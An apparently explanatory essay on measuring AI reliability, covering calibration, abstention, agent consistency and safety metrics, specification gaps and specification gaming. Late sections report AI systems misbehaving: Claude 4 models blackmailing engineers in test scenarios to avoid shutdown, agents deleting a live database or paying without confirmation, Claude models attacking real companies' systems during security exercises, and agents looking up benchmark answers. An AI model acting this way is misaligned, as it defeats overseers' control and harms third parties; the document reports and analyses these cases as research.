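Suppose a filter gives every payment a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, the filter is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it treats every payment alike. Tran and colleagues' definition also requires strong predictive performance, which is meant to exclude such a model. The choice of performance measure matters, however, because the filter still scores well on accuracy.

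Tran and colleagues use the Brier score, among other measures. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where fraud counts as 1 and a legitimate payment as 0. Lower scores are better, and the useless filter scores 0.00100. Suppose a second filter picks out 1% of payments, containing three quarters of all fraud, and gives each a 7.5% chance of being fraudulent. It gives the rest about 0.025%. This filter is also perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0.00094. The two scores are almost the same, yet with the second filter an operator could catch most fraud by checking one payment in 100. For rare events such as fraud, the share caught for a given number of checks is a more useful measure.

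The other hard case is a model that abstains on everything difficult. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model makes no errors if it always answers "I don't know", or if it answers only a fixed list of questions and arithmetic problems and declines the rest. Whether such a model is reliable depends on how the declined cases are handled. A hospital with enough radiologists could make good use of a system that clears only the obviously normal scans. A payment system with a 100-millisecond limit would need a simpler rule to decide the difficult payments, and would be only as reliable as that rule. A reliability claim should therefore give a minimum coverage as well as a maximum error rate, and should give both for separate groups of customers, since a traveller's payments are more likely than most to count as difficult.

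### Why models guess

Language models have often answered when they should have declined. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and none by declining, so guessing never lowers its expected score.

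Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. One declines the other 30, and the other guesses and gets 6 of them right. Ordinary scoring puts the guesser ahead by 76 to 70. With the penalty, the guesser's 24 wrong answers reduce its score to 4, while the other model keeps its 70.

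The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't prove that scoring is the main reason models guess, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under both scoring rules and compare them. They reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which fits their account. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also describes language models as systematically overestimating their chance of being right.

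Calibration alone would not stop the errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid those errors by declining to answer, and later models do so in some situations. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025. They usually declined correctly when a question left out necessary information, with stability scores of 0.92 to 0.95. On questions at the limits of their knowledge, the scores fell to 0.66–0.77, mainly because of questions with an impossible premise.

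### Errors where people expect them

A rival view is that a system is reliable if its errors fall where people expect them. Someone who knows that a model fails at long sums but never at short ones can safely use it for short sums, even if its average accuracy is poor. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, using addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transformations of text or data. They rated each question's difficulty by people's estimates of how likely an average person was to fail it, and sorted the models' answers into correct, wrong and avoidant.

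Models failed more often on questions that people found harder, but they also failed on easy ones, and almost no level of difficulty was free of errors. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers instead. They did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones. People asked to check the answers often accepted wrong ones as right. Their checking was reliable only for easy additions and for anagrams across a wider range of difficulty.

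These models dated from 2020 to 2023, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of the same faults in newer systems, including o1-preview, an early reasoning model, but examples don't show how common a fault is. A related problem is that a slight change of wording can make a model fail, which users have no reason to expect. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that GPT-5, released the same year, followed instructions about word counts 96% of the time, but only 88% when it also had to succeed on close variants of the same prompt. The smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical-assessment task, and several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another.

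More encouragingly, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy, with errors mostly on questions that required reasoning about probabilities or concerned changing scientific knowledge. A doctor could learn to check the answers to these kinds of questions. But different families of models gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so asking a second model would not have been a good check.

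Reliability depends on how many errors a model makes, as well as on whether they occur where people expect them. A model that fails on 1% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones matches expectations better than a model that fails on 1% of both, but the second model is better. Expectations matter most when a person checks the output and has to choose where to look. Nobody checks a payment in the 100 milliseconds before the filter returns a result, so the system has to rely on the model's own confidence to identify likely errors.

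## Reliability of AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, choosing which tools to use and acting on the results. A payment filter makes one decision per payment, but an agent that handles refunds might look up an order, read the shop's policy, check the customer's identity, send money and update the records. A mistake at any step can spoil the result. If a task takes 20 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of going right, an agent that doesn't catch and correct its mistakes will complete the task only about 82% of the time.

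Developers usually report a single success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes. This number doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. A success rate also doesn't show how the agent got its result. In another of their examples, an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller quoted a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so the task counts as a success, but anyone who guessed a reference could have changed someone else's booking. Real agents have made comparable mistakes. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without asking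 the user to confirm.

### Four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other industries judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns: consistency (behaving the same way when a task is repeated), robustness (coping with changed conditions), predictability (confidence that matches results) and safety (failures that do limited harm). They present their twelve measures as a practical starting point rather than a new definition of reliability. The classical definition requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of requests and fixed operating conditions, and in their view agents don't yet have any of these.

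Their main measure of consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p is the share of successful runs on each one. An agent that succeeds on 3 of 5 runs has p = 0.6 and scores 0.2², or 0.04, for that task. Success on 4 of 5 scores 0.36. Success on all five scores 1, and so does failure on all five, because the agent behaves the same way every time. An operator can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails. It is much harder to plan around an agent that approves a refund three times and refuses the same refund twice.

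This measure depends on accuracy, although the researchers describe their measures as independent of it. The average of a set of squared numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average, so an agent with overall accuracy a must score at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. A small number of runs also inflates the score. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because chance alone often produces four or five matching results.

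Other consistency measures compare the agent's actions, their order, and the time and money it uses. An agent that makes 3 tool calls for a request one time and 47 the next is hard to budget for.

Robustness is a ratio, capped at 1:

R = min(accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1)

The researchers calculate robustness separately for tool faults, changes in data formats and reworded instructions. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. A weak agent can do well on this measure because it has little accuracy to lose. Claude 3 Haiku, an early-2024 model, completed only 20.5% of a set of airline tasks but scored 0.98 for robustness, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

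For predictability, the agent finishes a task and then rates its confidence, c, between 0 and 1. The outcome y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is the Brier score turned round so that higher is better:

P = 1 − (1/T) Σ (c − y)²

An agent that always reported 50% would score 0.75. The researchers also report calibration and discrimination separately. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

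The safety score combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm this does:

S = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. On the airline tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a rule 6.4% of the time, with an average severity of 0.6, so it scored 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.962.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. They treat any decline in safety as a separate reason for concern, however good the other scores are. This is sensible, but the safety score is also an average. An agent that causes a disaster in 1% of tasks scores 0.99 for safety, and so does one that commits a trivial violation in 4%. An operator should therefore also check the number of severe violations.

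### Results for 15 models

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction and injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%. Where possible, they also turned off randomness in the models' choice of words, which probably made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

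Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Calibration improved clearly in newer models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where models became better at estimating their overall success rate without getting better at recognising which tasks they had failed. Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violations were financial, such as refunding the wrong amount.

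Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, but several models had trouble with reworded instructions, especially on GAIA. The result for tool faults may be too favourable because, in the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before an error reaches the agent. If the experiment worked this way, agents received an error in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

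Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team runs, describes two corrections. An earlier formula gave a consistency score of zero to any task on which the runs disagreed at all, so the older scores are not comparable with the current ones, which range from 0.55 to 0.87. The team also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers in a file or on the web, and blocked both routes. Nine of the 15 agents have predictability scores below 0.75, the score they would get by always reporting 50% confidence.

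The τ-bench results are based on few observations. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. These figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks rather than five, because 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. With three runs per task, a consistency of 0.829 means that outcomes differed between runs on 5 tasks. For the older GPT-5.2, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 60.3% and 0.795, which means that outcomes differed on 6 tasks. A difference of one task is too small to show that either model is more consistent.

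Whether reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on how one measures progress. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the failure rate on τ-bench fell by 48%, and the overall reliability score's shortfall from a perfect 1 fell by 42%, from 0.19 to 0.11. By this measure, reliability on τ-bench improved almost as much as accuracy. The evidence for a lag is stronger on GAIA, where the team found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

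The tracker has no results for models newer than these, and findings about language models go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings and judged that 44% no longer held for current models. The evidence on later agents is from other benchmarks, most of which measure only repeated success.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

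If an agent completes a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and succeeds every time with probability pᵏ. For p = 0.8 and k = 5, these probabilities are 99.97% and 33%. Researchers call the two measures pass@k and pass^k. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation and pass^k to the original τ-bench paper of 2024.

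Agents can rank very differently when they are judged on whether they succeed every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a 2026 benchmark of business workflows, ran each task 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of tasks but every time on only 18%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least once on 79% and every time on 48%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for average success but second for succeeding every time.

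An agent's failures are not independent, because some tasks are harder for it than others. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single attempts. If it had the same chance of passing every task, it would pass all eight attempts on about 5% of tasks, but it did so on 44%. Many of its failures were therefore concentrated on particular tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed more single attempts than GLM-5.2 (44% to 29%) but passed all eight attempts on slightly fewer tasks (13% to 16%).

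Whether an agent should be judged on succeeding at least once in several attempts or on succeeding every time depends on whether someone can check the result before it takes effect. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming agents, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved 36. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks on all five runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 9. A programmer who can test several versions of a program and keep the best would do better with Claude Opus 5.5. An agent that issues refunds needs to succeed every time, because each attempt sends money. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) makes the same argument for any agent whose tool calls have side effects. Its results also show that the first measure can hide large differences between models. The 19 models were within 7 percentage points of each other on succeeding at least once in five attempts,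 but 44 points apart on succeeding every time.

Researchers can measure rule-breaking in the same way. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gave agents 110 harmless-sounding requests that could lead to risky actions. GPT-6 Astra avoided violations on all five attempts for 73% of the requests, Claude Fable 5.1 for 37% and DeepSeek V4-Pro for 9%.

### Two objections

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent's reliability needs to be measured separately, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether its failures are predictable. One objection is that a capable enough agent will also be reliable. They accept this for a perfect agent, which would always succeed and could always be certain, but reply that current agents are far from perfect.

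Newer results partly support the objection. In *APIFlow-Bench*, the leading models lost only 2 to 4 points when they had to succeed on all five attempts instead of one, while a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, lost 26. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that build games, the rankings by single-attempt success and by success on all five attempts had a correlation of 0.90. A buyer who only wants to know which agents are better could often rely on ordinary accuracy, but can't infer from the ranking how often an agent will fail. Claude Fable 5, which came first in *OpenGameEval*, succeeded on 66% of single attempts but on all five for only 49% of tasks. Even easy questions cause occasional errors. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best chatbot scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of getting easy questions right every time.

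Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper* that reliability would stop being a separate concern for high-stakes autonomous work once accuracy reached somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. That threshold should also depend on the number of tasks and on the worst possible failure. At 10,000 refunds a day, 99.999% accuracy means about one mistake every ten days. A shop could tolerate a wrong €40 refund that often, but not the loss of its customer database.

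The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can give each measure a different weight or leave it out. This works for an operator who knows what the agent is for, but it also lets a seller pick the weights that make its product look best, so the weights should be fixed before testing. Variation can also help outside creative work. Programming usually calls for a correct result, but a programmer with good tests can benefit from an agent that tries something different each time.

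### Recovery and control

Pan and colleagues add two dimensions for agents that act on the world or keep a memory. Recoverability is the ability to detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. An operator can measure it by the average time to detect and repair a failure, and by how often attempts to undo the damage succeed. Governability is the ability to audit and constrain the agent's decisions over time, which includes tracing where its information came from and actually deleting data when required.

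Rabanser and colleagues leave out maintainability, which is close to recoverability, because it depends more on the surrounding infrastructure than on the agent's behaviour. That makes sense for comparing models, but an operator deploys a whole system, and a deleted database does far less damage if there is a recent backup. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, but giving it no more authority than an untrusted computer account. A separate component that the agent can't switch off should check each action before it takes effect.

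Governability is less obviously a part of reliability, but without records of what an agent did, an operator may be unable to count its failures, and so has little evidence of how reliable it is. Records alone don't make an agent reliable, since one that keeps perfect records could still get half its refunds wrong.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Pan and colleagues also require sound reasoning from generative systems. These systems often write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The steps should follow from the available information, rest on checked sources and not contradict each other when the task is repeated. If they don't, Pan and colleagues count this as a reasoning failure even when the answer is right.

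A correct decision reached by luck is poor evidence that an agent's next decision will be correct. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 14 days, and its agent approves a refund on day 12 because it made up a 30-day rule. The decision is right, but the same reasoning would wrongly approve a refund on day 20. Checking the trace, the record of the agent's steps, could reveal the made-up rule before the shop loses money.

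One objection to the requirement is that the trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a fluent trace can be a justification made up afterwards, and warn against treating a check of the trace as a certificate. An operator who relied on traces might reject an agent that decides well but explains itself badly, and accept one that does the opposite. Testing the agent on day-20 returns would expose the invented rule without interpreting the agent's reasoning, although testers can't think of every such case. The requirement would also be odd for a payment filter, which gives no reasons and can still be reliable.

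The older vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues works better here. In their terms, an invented rule is an error, and it becomes a failure only if it affects the service. An operator can record and investigate such errors without counting them as failures. But if the reasons are part of the service, as when the shop has to tell customers why it refused a refund, a correct refusal with an invented reason is a failure.

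### One refund agent, four verdicts

Suppose a shop's agent decides 10,000 refund requests a day. The shop tests it on 1,000 past requests, five times each. It gets 940 right every time, 40 right three times out of five, and 20 wrong every time, so its accuracy is 96.4%. In daily use, 0.3% of its answers arrive late. With invented requirements, the four approaches to reliability give these verdicts:

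| Approach | Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | For ordinary orders, at most 4% of requests decided wrongly or late | At most 3.9% | Reliable |
| Service-level | 99.9% of requests answered within 30 seconds | 99.7% | Unreliable |
| Unfamiliar data | For orders from a newly acquired shop, at least 60% of requests decided, with at most 5% of those decisions wrong | 70% decided, 4% of them wrong | Reliable |
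| Agent | Outcome consistency of at least 0.95, and no payment before an identity check | 0.962, but 0.2% of test runs paid without a check | Unreliable |

As with the payment filter, the classical test has to count failures per decision, because the agent fails about 16 times an hour. The agent fails the service-level test because it gives 30 late answers a day, and that test doesn't count the 360 wrong decisions it makes each day. It passes the test on unfamiliar data only because it hands 30% of the new shop's requests to staff, who need time to deal with them.

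The agent's consistency score in the test is high, even though chance partly determines the outcome of requests from about 400 customers a day. The unchecked payments all went to genuine customers, so the accuracy figure counts them as successes. Even if they all counted as high-severity violations, the safety score would be 0.998, and including it in an average would make the agent look better. In use, the agent would make about 20 unchecked payments a day, any of which could go to a thief.

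The classical test would also have failed the agent if its requirement had mentioned the identity check. Requiring sound reasoning could also make the agent fail. If 5% of its right decisions were based on rules it had made up, its failure rate would rise from 3.9% to about 8.7%.

The shop could add a separate component that blocks any payment without an identity check. The system would then pass the agent test with the same model. But the extra check takes time, and the system already answers too many requests late.

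## What designers intended, and where it gets lost

All four verdicts on the refund agent depended on the shop's written requirements. Such requirements can be wrong, so engineers carry out validation as well as verification. NASA's *Product Validation* describes verification as showing that a product meets every "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as showing that it works as customers and users expect in its intended environment, preferably with those users taking part. Some systems pass verification and then fail validation, which NASA warns can lead to a redesign or even the end of the project.

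Suppose a bank's specification requires a payment filter to catch at least three quarters of fraudulent payments, block at most 1 in 1,000 legitimate ones and answer within 100 milliseconds. Among a million payments there are 900 frauds of €5 and 100 frauds of €500. The filter catches 750 of the small frauds and none of the large ones, and it stays within the other two limits, so it passes verification. But it has stopped only €3,750 of the €54,500 in attempted fraud, or about 7%. The bank wanted to reduce its losses, so the filter fails validation.

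A specification can also fail because of what its writers assumed about the world. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a formula from Zave and Jackson:

D, S ⊨ R

R is the requirements, or what people want to be true once the machine is running. S specifies what the machine must do, and D is a set of assumptions about its surroundings. The symbol ⊨ means D and S together guarantee R. If the bank requires that honest customers can always pay, it might specify that the filter asks a blocked customer to try another card. This works only if customers carry a second card. For a machine-learning system, D also includes the assumption that new data will resemble the training data.

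### Four stages

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room quickly without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer builds into the system, perhaps a score that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot does. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) credits the terms "ideal" and "design" specification to Ortega and Maini (2018).

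In most organisations a written document comes between the designer's wishes and the score, which makes four stages:

| Stage | Payment filter | What can go wrong before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (ideal specification) | Reduce losses from fraud without turning honest customers away | Nobody writes down part of the purpose |
| Written specification | Catch three quarters of fraud and wrongly block at most 1 in 1,000 legitimate payments | The training score measures something else |
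| Training objective (design specification) | Predict whether the cardholder will dispute the payment within seven days | The model learns something that works only in training |
| Behaviour in use (revealed specification) | Approve or block each payment | |

### From purpose to specification

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) calls the difference between what people want and their stated requirements the requirement gap. Omission, ambiguity, conflict or a change of mind can cause it, and people often discover what they want only by using the product. Writing the requirements more carefully at the start therefore can't close the gap completely.

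*Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) gives an example of omission. A chemical company installed a central control room where staff could monitor data from the whole plant, but it gave them less control than they had expected. Experienced operators had been anticipating problems by noticing a new smell or a change in a sound as they walked around, and they couldn't do this from the control room. Such knowledge seldom gets into a requirement because the people who have it may not be aware of using it.

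### From specification to training objective

Engineers train a model to do well on a score that is usually a simplified substitute for what they want. In a boat-racing video game, researchers wanted an agent to win the race but rewarded it with the game's points. Rudner and Toner describe how the agent learned to earn the most points by looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, without finishing the race. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Animals can do this too. A captive dolphin that received fish for bringing litter to its handler hid the litter and tore off small pieces, one for each fish.

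Engineers usually notice a failure as obvious as the burning boat before release, but subtler mismatches can last longer. The payment filter in the table learns from disputes that arrive within seven days, because a full count of fraud takes weeks. Small monthly thefts that cardholders overlook will rarely appear in those disputes, so the model learns to treat such payments as legitimate. Amazon had a similar problem with a tool that rated job applicants. Its engineers wanted high ratings for strong candidates but trained the model to favour people who resembled earlier hires. After several months they found that it gave lower ratings to résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool, but badly chosen targets have also affected public decisions.

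Designers can replace a hand-written score with people's judgements. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of comparisons in which people chose the better of two videos. This method helps when people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. But the model learns to predict what its raters prefer, and Rudner and Toner point out that the method doesn't guarantee the intended result.

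### Written statements for language models

A general-purpose language model has no single task, so its developer has to describe how it should behave across many kinds of request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) starts from three goals: models should be useful to developers and users, not cause serious harm, and not cause OpenAI to lose its licence to operate. Since these goals can conflict, the document sets out a chain of command for deciding which instructions a model should follow. OpenAI explains separately that the goals are not instructions to the model. The company aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want models to pursue that aim on their own initiative.

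Anthropic has a comparable document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it also uses to produce training material. The document covers Anthropic's general-use models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI likewise acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. Anyone checking a model against such a document therefore needs to know whether, and how completely, the developer meant it to apply to that model.

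The documents can be faulty. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for contradictions and gaps using requests that set one value against another. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write a request for each pair. They also produced versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one request, the user asked for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

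Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. Most of the models disagreed with one another on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 varied requests.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the *Model Spec*, using the majority verdict of three language models. All five failed the check on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues argue that if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. In some cases they clearly were. For example, when a request was for information that could serve either research or harm, the instruction to assume good intentions conflicted with the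 safety rules, so any answer broke one or the other.

Other cases are less clear. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the *Model Spec* tells models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion and includes an example in which the model helps a tobacco company without moralising. The researchers attribute the refusals to a tension between factual accuracy and openness to all views. But the document may have been clear and the models may not have followed it. Models from one company may share a flaw, so all five refusing doesn't prove that the rules are contradictory.

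The judges often disagreed too. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68–77% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, one judge accepted a homeschool science plan because everything in it was true, while another rejected it because it left out evolution. If one judge's objection is enough to count as a failure, the share of the most divisive requests on which all five models failed rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. The study is therefore good evidence that the rules are ambiguous, but it does not reliably measure how often models violate them. Its figures also do not apply to ordinary conversations, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict.

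### From training to behaviour

A model can learn the wrong behaviour even when the specification and the score are good. In one form of this, which DeepMind (2022) calls goal misgeneralisation, the system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training.

Anthropic found a related problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations, but in the tests the models acted as agents with tools.

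Their first remedy was to train the model Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations like those in the tests. The rate of misconduct, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. But training on test-like situations did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, so a good test score was no longer strong evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

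The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These conversations were much less like the tests, since the assistant had nothing to gain and no tools to use. Yet they matched the best earlier result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did best overall on an older version of the audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

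Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than only showing good behaviour. The fall from 15% to 3% supports this, because the situations were of the same kind and the main change was in the explanations. The advice experiment is harder to interpret. Its answers went through a final rewrite to bring them closer to the constitution, and without that step the misconduct rate was 19%. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from generally better answers rather than from the reasons in them.

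### The simulation incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, covering seven test runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. Each model was doing a security exercise to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left internet access available.

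The purpose was sound, since a developer needs to know how well a model can attack computers before releasing it. But the written specification set no limits on targets, which is a requirement gap. It also assumed an environment that differed from the real one, which *Reality Is the Final Verifier* calls a model gap. In Zave and Jackson's terms, D was false. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated.

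In July the company treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the exercises with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the target was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. Better instructions might well have prevented that incident.

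Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when it saw stronger signs that its surroundings were real, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A third model, used for internal research, stopped when it realised the systems were real, but carried on in most reruns. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task.

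For Mythos 5, then, the faulty instructions mattered, but so did the gap between training and behaviour. A separate incident supports this reading. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so an accidental connection could not have been the cause.

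It is unclear whether the training objective was also at fault. Anthropic found biased reasoning in training records, but such reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and the company found no single root cause. The models kept to their assigned task, much as the boat kept collecting points, but this resemblance doesn't show that training had rewarded recklessness.

The checks before release failed too, because no earlier exercise had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These rates may not carry over to real systems, since the newer models acted only after describing their surroundings as simulated, which was correct this time. Most of this evidence comes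 from the company that made the models, which has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### Whose intent counts

Validation checks a system against its purpose, but the people involved may not agree on that purpose. NIST notes that a designer may judge a system's trustworthiness differently from the organisation that deploys it. The payment filter's maker may want a high detection rate to advertise, while the bank wants low losses, and the shops and their customers want legitimate payments to go through.

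The filter can meet the bank's overall limit on wrongly blocked payments and still block some customers far more often than others. Of a million legitimate payments, 10,000 come from travellers. The filter wrongly blocks 200 of these and 800 of the rest. Its overall error rate is 1 in 1,000, exactly the bank's limit, but it blocks 2% of travellers' payments, about 25 times the rate for everyone else.

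A chain of command like OpenAI's settles whose instructions a model should follow, but it leaves out people who are affected by the model's decisions and don't instruct it. They depend on the general rule against serious harm, and refusing a traveller's hotel payment might not break that rule. NIST recommends consulting a broad set of interested parties before deploying a system. This would help travellers, though Shaw cites older planning research that found some people won't voice opinions that challenge social norms.

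The bank might reply that nobody intended to refuse travellers. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that every output of a machine-learning system, even one nobody foresaw, can be traced to earlier human choices. That is a good reason to hold the bank responsible for choosing a single overall limit. It doesn't show that the bank wanted to refuse travellers, but the bank can be responsible without having wanted that.

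The designer's intent is enough for verification, because anyone can check a system against a document. For validation, the operator should at least name the groups whose purposes it considered and set a separate limit for each. The operator may not be able to meet all the limits. If the bank lowered the travellers' rate to 1 in 1,000, it would probably have to approve more fraudulent purchases from abroad, and would then have to decide how much extra fraud to accept.

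## Checking behaviour against intent

A bank that has set one limit for travellers and another for its other customers still has to check whether its filter stays within them. It can test the filter before release, search for bad behaviour, prove some properties mathematically, release it in stages and monitor it in use, but a pass means something different with each method.

### Behavioural tests

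The most common test uses held-out data, which are past cases with known outcomes that engineers kept out of training. Engineers run the filter on these cases and count its mistakes, ideally for each group of customers separately. A pass shows that the filter's error rates on similar payments are within the limits, with an uncertainty that depends on the number of cases.

If engineers pick test payments at random from the same months as the training payments, both sets will contain purchases by the same gangs, sometimes with the same cards, and the fraud filter will look better than it is. Training on January to June and testing on July is closer to real use, though the test still can't include fraud methods that thieves invent in August.

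Some tests don't need known outcomes. In an invariance test, engineers change something in the input that shouldn't matter and check that the output stays the same. This is a special case of a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, even if nobody knows the right output for either. Three such tests for the payment filter might be:

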